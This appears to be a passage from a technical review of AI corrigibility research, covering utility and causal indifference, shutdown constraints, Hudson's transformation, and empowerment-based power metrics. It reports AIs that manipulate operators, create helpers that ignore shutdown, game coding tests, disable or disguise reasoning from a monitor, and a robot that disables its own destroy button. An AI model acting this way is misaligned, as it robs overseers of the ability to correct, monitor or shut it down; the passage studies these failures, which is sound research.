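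In 2023 Turner added a much harsher comment, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The post had treated reward functions as goals and trained systems as optimal. In practice, Turner wrote, reward mostly serves to update a network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing it. The argument therefore applies to an AI that maximises a payoff over outcomes, but gives little evidence about whether training produces one.

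Violating the axioms may not be a defect either. The usual argument against violating them is that someone could exploit the agent through a series of trades. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* points out that such arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, so they are not theorems. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a proposal by Thornley for agents that violate the axioms. These agents compare only histories of the same length, so they have no reason to give anything up for a longer one by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

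### Paying the AI to be indifferent

A reader of Turner's post suggested compensating the AI for whatever it loses when humans correct it, so that it would gain nothing by manipulating them. Turner replied that the AI would also lose nothing by manipulating them, so it might still do so.

This compensation is the idea behind utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Carey and Everitt state it for their shutdown problem, in which the human's request ($H=1$ to continue, $H=0$ to shut down) comes between the AI's two decisions. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the AI's normal task and $R^S$ a reward for shutting down properly. If the human asks for shutdown, the AI also receives

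$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0],$$

where $\pi_1$ is its policy for the first decision. If the human asks for shutdown with probability $q$, the AI expects

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] + q\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0] + f(\pi_1)\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1].$$

The probability $q$ cancels out, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. (The last line of the printed algorithm has $R^N$ instead of $R^S$ in the compensated term, which would prevent the cancellation.) The compensation is fixed by the second decision, and a large enough penalty for continuing to run makes the AI shut down if it can.

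But the AI makes its first decision as if a shutdown request could never come. Suppose it can delegate a job to helper programs in three ways, and that $R^S$ is −100 if any helper keeps running after a shutdown request. The numbers are only illustrative:

| First decision | Task reward if told to continue | Reward if told to stop | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
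|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers that stop on request, with full reports to the human | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Helpers that stop on request, without reports | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Helpers that ignore shutdown, without reports | 13 | −100 | 13 | −87 |

Under utility indifference, the AI chooses the helpers that ignore shutdown, because the compensation for that choice is 13 + 100 = 113, which cancels the penalty. For the same reason, the AI has no incentive to maintain a shutdown button that is useful only during shutdown.

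Carey and Everitt prove in their Proposition 16 that utility indifference works under four conditions:

1. Any first decision that is best for the task, assuming the human says "continue", leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the AI can still obey every shutdown request the human actually makes.
3. Both requests always have some chance of occurring.
4. Every policy the AI could follow is cautious.

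With a large enough penalty for continuing to run, the AI then obeys the requests the human makes, but it may not obey requests the human would make only after changing their mind. The helpers that ignore shutdown violate the second condition. Leaving out the reports violates the first condition if the human needs them to notice a problem. Most of the protection comes from these assumptions, because the AI's objective does not make them true.

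### Planning for both answers

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, makes the AI plan for both requests while ignoring any influence it has over which one comes. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

The first term covers a request to continue, and the second covers a request to shut down. The AI can't raise its score by making either request more likely. But it must still be ready for shutdown, so it rejects the helpers that won't stop, which now score 13 − 100 = −87.

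Proposition 17 therefore needs weaker conditions. An obedient policy must exist, and for every sufficiently large shutdown penalty, the policies that maximise the objective must be cautious and keep the human vigilant. The AI is then fully shutdown instructable, because the second term covers even requests the human would never normally make.

The proposition still assumes vigilance. This matters because, in the table, an AI under causal indifference chooses the helpers without reports, since writing reports reduces task reward by one point and informing the human earns nothing.

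Carey and Everitt give an example in which indifference harms the human. An operator is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or to continue, and normally asks for whichever they want. If the AI manipulates the operator, they sometimes fail to request a shutdown they need, which gives them −4. Manipulation also raises the AI's task reward, and indifference doesn't remove this gain, only the gain from changing the request. So under both kinds of indifference the AI manipulates the operator, though not in order to stay on, and then does what they ask. The operator gets −1/4 on average, compared with 0 from shutdown.

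### Making control a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm excludes such policies directly. The AI maximises any reward $R$, but may choose only among policies that satisfy

$$P^\pi(\text{human is vigilant})=1,\quad P^\pi(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1,\quad \mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge 0.$$

These are vigilance, obedience and caution, so if any policy meets all three, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. In the table, the algorithm would choose the helpers with full reports if the human needs the reports to stay vigilant. It can't violate any of the three requirements to get a higher task reward.

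The proof is immediate because the algorithm assumes what the other methods failed to provide. For every policy it considers, the AI must be able to predict whether the human would fail to shut it down when they need to, whether everything it started would stop, and what stopping would be worth to the human. The guarantee holds even if the reward $R$ is wrong, but it requires these predictions to be correct, and two of them depend on the human's utility function.

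### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi avoids the human's utility function by rewarding observable signs of good conduct and giving them more weight than the task. The AI adds up five scores, which the paper calls utility heads:

- $U_1$, deference, is +1 if the AI waits for the human and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- $U_2$, switch access, falls below 0 if the AI changes the expected chance that the off switch works.
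- $U_3$, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, low impact, is minus the attainable utility preservation penalty for changing a set of auxiliary functions.
- $U_5$, usefulness, is the ordinary task payoff, between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ must also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5,$$

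where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty above zero. If $B$ is 10 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are enough. An AI that waits instead of acting then gains 2 × 313 = 626 points for deference. At worst, it loses 404 for truthfulness, 201 for impact and 20 for usefulness, a total of 625. Waiting therefore always wins.

Similar comparisons for lying and for impact complete the proof. In a one-round off-switch game with hidden information, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has no impact on the auxiliary functions, and maximises usefulness only within those limits. This holds however much the AI knows and however often the human errs. The AI therefore keeps deferring even when it is confident, but it also waits for permission from someone with poor judgment, such as a toddler.

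Nayebi motivates the design with a proof that no AI maximising a single stream of reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements in every environment. In the proof, the AI can replace its reward with a higher constant, and always does. But the design's five scores also add up to one number. They escape Turner's argument because $U_1$ rewards waiting itself, whatever the outcome, not because the scores are separate.

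An AI that sends only true messages can still influence the human's decision. Once the higher-ranked scores are settled, the AI sends whichever true message leads to the highest expected usefulness. If its measure of usefulness is wrong, it will choose the true statements most likely to win approval for the wrong action, much as Armstrong's valet could. Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact penalty to limit the damage.

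That penalty can also work against the task. With the weights above, an approved action worth 10 that changes the auxiliary functions by 0.1 on average gains 10 points for usefulness and loses 20.1 for impact, so the AI would score higher if the human refused. The proof avoids this case by assuming that a truthful message with no impact is always available, so a designer has to choose auxiliary functions that the task won't disturb. Nayebi's 2026 workshop version compares the AI's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. It also adds an auxiliary function that penalises changes to the AI's own five scores and their weights.

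Nayebi's proof that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent also applies to this design, since the assistant whose overseer approved everything was following this policy. The five scores ensure only obedience, so Nayebi adds vigilance and caution as assumptions and then uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to guarantee that the human benefits.

A real system would have to learn the scores from data. If the learned total is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and the AI's policy falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the chance of a failure in one round is at most

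$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big),$$

where the $\Delta$s measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three inequalities. The weights in the example satisfy them only just, so even with perfect planning and an error of 0.01, the bound is 44 per cent. Weights of 650, 402, 401, 400 and 1 reduce it to about 0.3 per cent for the same error, although larger weights also magnify mistakes in the scores they multiply.

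The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It requires each $\Delta$ to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round relative to the present one and $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. Nayebi notes that raising $\alpha_1$ can't meet this condition when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. The ordering of the weights makes the limit tighter still. Since $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$ and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, the guarantee as stated covers only an AI with $\gamma$ below 1/9.

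In the game with many rounds, any helper the AI creates inherits the five scores. This protects against the AI's own choices, but not against someone who hacks a helper and replaces its objective. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever misbehave, since one could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given computer program halts. It is feasible, however, to check whether an agent misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

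### Rewarding the AI as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, ICML 2026) gives a method for converting almost any goal into one that accepts updates sent through a channel the designers have chosen. An update can be a new goal or a shutdown.

In Hudson's main example, an AI has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere prevents such requests. By default, the AI goes straight to the target and ignores any request. If the designers forbid it to ignore requests, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile until a request comes.

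The transformation lets the AI refuse updates at no cost. Refusing is then the cheapest way to keep its goal, so it has no reason to make a detour to the button. Each action then earns the reward the AI would expect if it took that action and refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses. Accepting updates earns a small bonus $\delta$ on top:

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbf 1[i=1].$$

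Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ and refusing updates, $a_1$ means taking $a$ and accepting them, and $Q_G$ is the total future reward the AI expects under its original goal. The AI maximises only the reward for its present choice. It still takes the future into account, because $Q_G$ includes future reward, but it gains nothing by preserving its goal for later choices.

Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, a shutdown request comes half the time, and $\delta$ is 0.1:

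| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The best choice is now to go straight and accept. The AI gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The design therefore avoids Turner's dilemma, in which any reward for being corrected also rewarded the AI for causing the correction.

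Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. If each action has the same effects whichever goal the AI has, the AI performs as well as before until someone requests an update. No other corrigible goal would achieve more of the original one. The AI will also let people interrupt it partway through an action. Because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, tampering with the reward comes too late to help. An extended version penalises the creation of incorrigible helpers but assumes that the designers know which actions create them.

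The AI can still escape control in some ways. If it loses nothing by blocking updates, the transformation gives it no strict reason not to block them, so Hudson advises setting up the channels so that the AI loses at least a little by disrupting them. The AI may also block an update as a side effect of something else. And it chooses each action as if nothing would stop it, so a cooking robot might leave a pan on the stove, expecting to come back, then accept a shutdown and let the pan burn. Hudson relies on the original goal to make the AI cautious and have it keep the human informed, so that goal has to get both right.

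Hudson's grid-world tests compared the transformation with standard training, small and large rewards for updates, and a rule that forced the AI to accept updates. In one test, the AI was meant to disable an unauthorised shutdown tile but leave an authorised one working. It usually did so with the transformed goal and almost never with the alternatives. In the other, an AI that collected ripe and unripe fruit received an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. With the transformed goal, it behaved most like it would have without updates. Large rewards for updates came close, but made the AI pass over ripe fruit beside it to look for fruit that would trigger an update.

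Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such a plan. Averaged over the three models, the results in per cent were:

| | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told they could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
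|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| Exploits the monitor caught | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2 | 17.3 | 0.1 |

The models almost entirely stopped resisting the monitor but exploited the tests as often as before. The transformation is meant to have this effect, since it leaves the original goal in place for people to correct. However, the experiment only described the transformed goal in a prompt, so it shows that these models can follow such a description, not that training would instil the goal. None of the three groups was told just to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked as well. Hudson expects training to produce more robust behaviour than prompting, even in a network that doesn't pursue its reward as a goal, because training would always reward accepting an update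 more than refusing it.

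## Keeping options open for every possible goal

The objectives in the previous section protect the human's chance to decide, but that chance matters little if the AI has already removed every option the human might have chosen. Some researchers have therefore tried to reward an AI directly for what people can still achieve, whatever they turn out to want.

### From the AI's options to the human's

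Attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Nayebi adapted, is an early and cautious attempt. The original version, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, penalizes the AI for any change in how well it could do on its auxiliary payoff functions. Smashing a vase lowers how well the AI could do on a function that rewards keeping the vase intact, so the AI has a reason to walk around the vase even if nobody has told it to.

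However, Heitzig and Potham point out that the penalty measures how much an action reduces what the AI itself could attain, not what people can do. A household robot that locks the pantry and keeps the key incurs no penalty because it can still make every dish, but its owner can no longer cook. If the robot gives the owner its only key, it is penalized for losing options, even though the owner gains them.

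Empowerment can measure the human's side. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and later states:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\, I(a;\,s'\mid s),$$

where $a$ is a sequence of actions, $s'$ is the state of the world when the sequence ends, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Empowerment therefore measures how much the actions could influence the outcome, not how much they usually do. An owner with three buttons that each produce a different dish has an empowerment of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If two of the buttons produce soup, it is 1 bit, and if the robot makes soup whatever the owner presses, it is 0.

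### Tests on simulated and real people

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), added the human's empowerment to an AI's reward, with a weight $c$:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The original reward covers matters unrelated to the human's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and another leads to the same place as a third, so the robot has no reason to open all four.

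They first tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The AI could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. They compared it with an AI that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves. When blocks surrounded the person on all four sides, the results over 100 trials were:

| Method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
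|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximise empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Know the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Inference failed when the AI put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the AI no further information, so neither ever made progress. The empowerment AI always moved the blocks out of the way, but it took about twice as many steps as successful inference because it cleared paths the person didn't need.

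Computing empowerment is too slow for real-time use with people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. The AI simulates ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measures how widely their end points vary. They tested this with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17 per cent without it.

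The bonus made the copilot steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. Both copilots received a reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment does not show that empowerment alone is enough.

When the weight $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can reach more places from the air than after landing, so a copilot that gives most weight to options has a reason to prevent the landing. The same problem can arise outside games, because people often give up options to get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. This leaves them fewer choices of holiday destination,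 but nobody would want an AI to stop them for that reason.

Myers and colleagues measure what they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$ and $s^+$ is the state at a random later time. There is no maximum here, because the information depends on how the human actually behaves. To estimate it, the AI learns successor representations, which are compact summaries of the states likely to follow. One predicts later states with knowledge of the human's latest action, and another does so without it. The AI earns more when the two predictions differ more, that is, when the human's action makes more difference to what happens later.

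This worked in larger grids with five to ten blocks, where the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The tests also included Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the simulated human scored 91 points with the new AI, 69 with a random assistant, 39 with an AI that inferred the human's reward, and 5 with the 2020 method. In another kitchen, the AI waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. None of these tests involved real people.

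Myers and colleagues also prove that under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a floor under the human's average reward $J$. If $\beta$ measures how rational the human is and the AI looks far enough ahead,

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The average is over a uniform range of reward functions, so the floor is not guaranteed for any particular goal. The proof also assumes that the human can reach any state given enough time, which excludes the irreversible moves that make human control hard to preserve.

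### Leaving the programmer the decisions

Effective empowerment is zero when someone's next action is completely predictable, however important that action is. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train a coding assistant. Its method, Empower, teaches a language model to write code that the programmer would predictably have written anyway, and to stop at the first real decision.

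The training data are finished programs. From a random point in a program, a second copy of the model estimates how likely the text that follows is, and the method picks the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far}) < \eta.$$

The simulations use $\eta = 0.32$, which requires the continuation to have a probability above 80 per cent. The estimating model isn't given the programming problem, so it can't use knowledge of the goal.

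Eighteen people then used an Empower assistant with $\eta = 4$ and an untrained model that could write up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Fourteen of them expected to enjoy the Empower assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the Empower assistant. The test covered only competition problems, and each participant spent just 15 minutes with each assistant.

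In this study, programmers could reject any suggestion. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could also take predictable actions automatically. This is riskier for human control because the measure depends on how predictable a decision is, and a vigilant human is most useful when they do something rare. If someone approves 99 out of 100 requests to delete old files, their approval is highly predictable, so an agent trained this way would delete the files without asking, even in the one case where they would have refused.

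Counting options may also miss some ways of losing control in a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, treats alignment with a person's own values as central to empowerment. In one of its examples, someone is unknowingly pressured during a conversation with an assistant to think that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. That person can still reach every outcome they could before, so a count of reachable outcomes would not change.

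### Counting the goals a person can attain

Channel capacity is as high for the AI that mixes up everyone's orders as for one that gets them right. Heitzig and Potham therefore start from goals and from a model of how people would pursue them. For person $h$ with goal $g$, they define the attainment capability $C$ in state $s$ as

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ attains } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended without } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_h^g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

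This is the probability that the person attains the goal when acting on it, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. The person's power is then

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. At $\zeta = 2$, if we ignore delay and count only final outcomes as goals, some simple cases look like this:

| What the person can do | Chance of attaining each goal | Sum of squares | Power |
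|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two sure outcomes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Nothing, since one outcome is certain | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses, each with the same two outcomes | ½, ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
| Choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |

In the third row, the choice makes no difference because the outcome is entirely random. Heitzig and Potham argue for $\zeta = 2$ partly because it puts power in this case as far below zero as full control puts it above. Their general rule for the set of goals rules out negative power, since every state, including the present one, must attain some goal. If we add a goal that the present state attains, power in the first and third rows becomes 1.58 and 0.58 bits.

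The preference for reliability can conflict with non-obstruction. Power is higher in the second row than in the third, so an AI with this objective would guarantee one goal and make the other impossible rather than leave the person an even chance of each. Someone with the other goal would go from a 50 per cent chance of achieving it to none.

The next layer combines everyone's power in one number:

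$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

People with little power contribute most to the sum, and the larger $\xi$ is, the more the AI cares about them. The last layer covers the future:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount for later times, $\eta$ makes periods of low power count more than periods of high power, and $\rho$ does the same for unlucky futures compared with lucky ones. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the coding assistant's threshold.)

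The robot chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected long-term power after each action, so it does not always take the action that leads to the highest $L$. With $\beta_r = 3$, an action whose $Q$ is one bit higher is eight times as likely. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximisation because their metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the metric could damage those aspects.

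### Menus, confirmations and commitments

The model of human mistakes affects how many options the robot offers. Suppose a person picks the option they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$ from a menu of $k$ options, where a larger $\beta$ again means better choices. Proposition 7 shows that the best menu then has about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

options. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six:

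| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham see the limit on options as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but six is still a lot. With six options, a person gets what they want only 60 per cent of the time, and as $\beta$ rises, the best menu for $\zeta = 2$ grows so fast that this share falls towards one half. A robot that expanded the menu from two options to six would also obstruct both of the original goals, lowering the chance of achieving each from 88 to 60 per cent.

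Proposition 8 is about a person who wants the robot to do A or B and makes a mistake at each step with probability $\epsilon$. The robot decides in advance how many times, $k$, the person must give the same answer, counting the original order. If any answer differs, they start again. The person's capability for either goal is

$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}.$$

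With a 10 per cent error rate and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, $C$ is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best choice is therefore $k = 2$, an order and one confirmation. The confirmation reduces the chance of the wrong action from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second confirmation would reduce it further, but the extra delay would lower $C$ by more than the added accuracy would raise it.

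The proposition assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that also cares about future power has another reason to ask, because the person can still choose as long as the robot hasn't acted. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. But the same incentive to wait made the Lunar Lander copilot hover, and how long the robot delays depends on its parameters.

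They also predict that the robot will make binding commitments, such as promising what it will do in response to a given command. A person who knows how the robot will react can plan better and so achieve more goals. In the dinner game, an owner who doesn't know that the robot cooks whatever they name might not bother to name anything.

### The button that destroys the robot

Proposition 10, the hardest result to accept, concerns a person who has $y$ bits of power with the robot's help and $x$ bits without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that permanently destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because pausing and destroying the robot are among the goals they might have. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ at each step and destroy it with probability $q$, and either action takes away its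 help.

For most values of these numbers, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button enabled unless $p$, $q$ or $y-x$ is too large. A pause only interrupts the robot's help to the person, while destruction ends it permanently, and the button is worth just one bit.

In their numerical example, the robot's help is worth 10 bits, and the pause button stays on if the person pauses it in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps. The proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, however, whereas the definition of $L$ raises 2 to a negative multiple of that number. If we use the definition, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, enabling the pause button is better than disabling both if

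$$\gamma_r\,p\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)<1.$$

For a 10-bit advantage and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the limit is then about 1 step in 1,000. The general conclusion still holds, but the robot tolerates far fewer interruptions:

| Value of the robot's help | Pause button stays on if the person pauses it in | Destroy button also stays on if the person destroys it, at each step, with a chance below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any share of steps | 1 in 590 |
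| 3 bits | Under 14% of steps | 1 in 2,800 |
| 5 bits | Under 3.3% of steps | 1 in 9,500 |

The last column assumes a pause in 1 per cent of steps. A robot whose help is worth 3 bits lets the person reach eight times as many goals. A robot accepts less interruption when it estimates that its help is more useful.

This is very different from obedience. One of the person's possible goals in the example is to be rid of the robot, and the robot makes that goal unattainable because the other goals outweigh it. The person could use a pause as a shutdown if they could make it last, but the robot also disables the pause button if it expects them to use it too much.

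Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, the robot also learns nothing when someone presses the button, because $p$ and $q$ are fixed. If its world model is wrong and it is reducing people's power, it will still calculate that they need its help, so it will disable the button. Carey's AI with the sign error ignored its off switch for much the same reason.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They argue that it refuses only when doing so increases human power as their metric measures it, so it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. They still describe the robot as corrigible, because it asks for confirmation and hesitates before irreversible changes. It does not meet Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility, because it can resist being turned off. Heitzig and Potham's argument would be more convincing if the metric could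 be corrected once the robot was running.

They suggest ways to hedge against failure. The robot could assume that it will sometimes stop working, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it. It could also assume a small chance of becoming an agent that minimises human power. That might give it a reason to keep the destroy button working, but they don't prove that it would.

### When people get in each other's way

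Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet, even if the assistant doesn't know they exist.

They model this with a user, a bystander and an assistant that maximises the user's effective empowerment. Write $J_B(\pi)$ for the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

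$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi)>0,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, such as acting at random. They prove that this happens when the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed whatever the bystander gains elsewhere.

In grids full of boxes and walls, it happened in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The choice of baseline also matters. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes clear a bystander's path by accident, so a bystander who is worse off than with a random assistant may not be worse off than with no assistant. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to the assistant's behaviour, as people would.

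The aggregation in Heitzig and Potham's objective is meant to prevent such trades. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and the robot could move a box so that one has 2 bits and the other has none. The total stays at 2 bits, but with $\xi = 1$, $P$ falls from 0 to $-\log_2(0.25+1)$, or about −0.32, so moving the box counts as a loss.

Corollary 4.1 shows that if $k \le 2^\xi-1$, no gain for $k$ people with 1 bit each can make up for another person falling from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 2$, even unlimited power for three people wouldn't justify taking away a fourth person's last choice between two sure outcomes. The same holds at any starting level, so if four people each have 20 bits, no gain for three of them can justify a loss of 1 bit for the fourth.

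Powerful people get much less protection. With $\xi = 1$, the robot prefers two people with 1 bit of power each to one with 10 bits and one with none. It would therefore reduce one person's choice from 1,024 sure outcomes to two in order to increase another's from one to two. Non-obstruction, applied to each person separately, would forbid this. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

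The objective also allows some deception. The robot may give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs would help them coordinate, because they could then attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts.

### What the robot still has to know

A robot with this objective doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal, but it does need a model of how the world works, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people would act on each one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from the way they pursue them, so the robot still needs more than observed behaviour to build that last model.

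Mistakes in this model can make the person much less likely to choose correctly. If a person's $\beta$ is 2 but the robot estimates it as 4, the robot will offer about 54 options instead of 6. The person will then choose correctly only 12 per cent of the time, although the robot predicts about half.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a model in which people act partly from habit and partly by noisy planning, and expect others to follow social norms. Their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, has people plan as if the robot will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. A designer can change the robot's behaviour by changing its model of people, but a less accurate model also makes its estimates of their power less accurate.

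The set of goals can also distort the result. If the set lists eight kinds of soup and only one roast, a kitchen that can make every soup but no roast gives its owner 3 bits, while one that can make one soup and the roast gives 1 bit. An owner who wants a roast would prefer the second kitchen. Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which avoids the need for a list. The count then depends on how finely the world model divides up states, and they warn that errors in that choice, in the goals or in the model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking".

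So far they have tested the objective only through proofs and small worked examples, and they call for experiments with real people and independent attempts to make it fail. They also suggest that the robot could start by weighting every goal equally and gradually give more weight to the goals a person seems to have. It would then behave more like the AI in an assistance game. That would make it more useful when its guess is right, but it would have less reason to protect goals it now considered unlikely.
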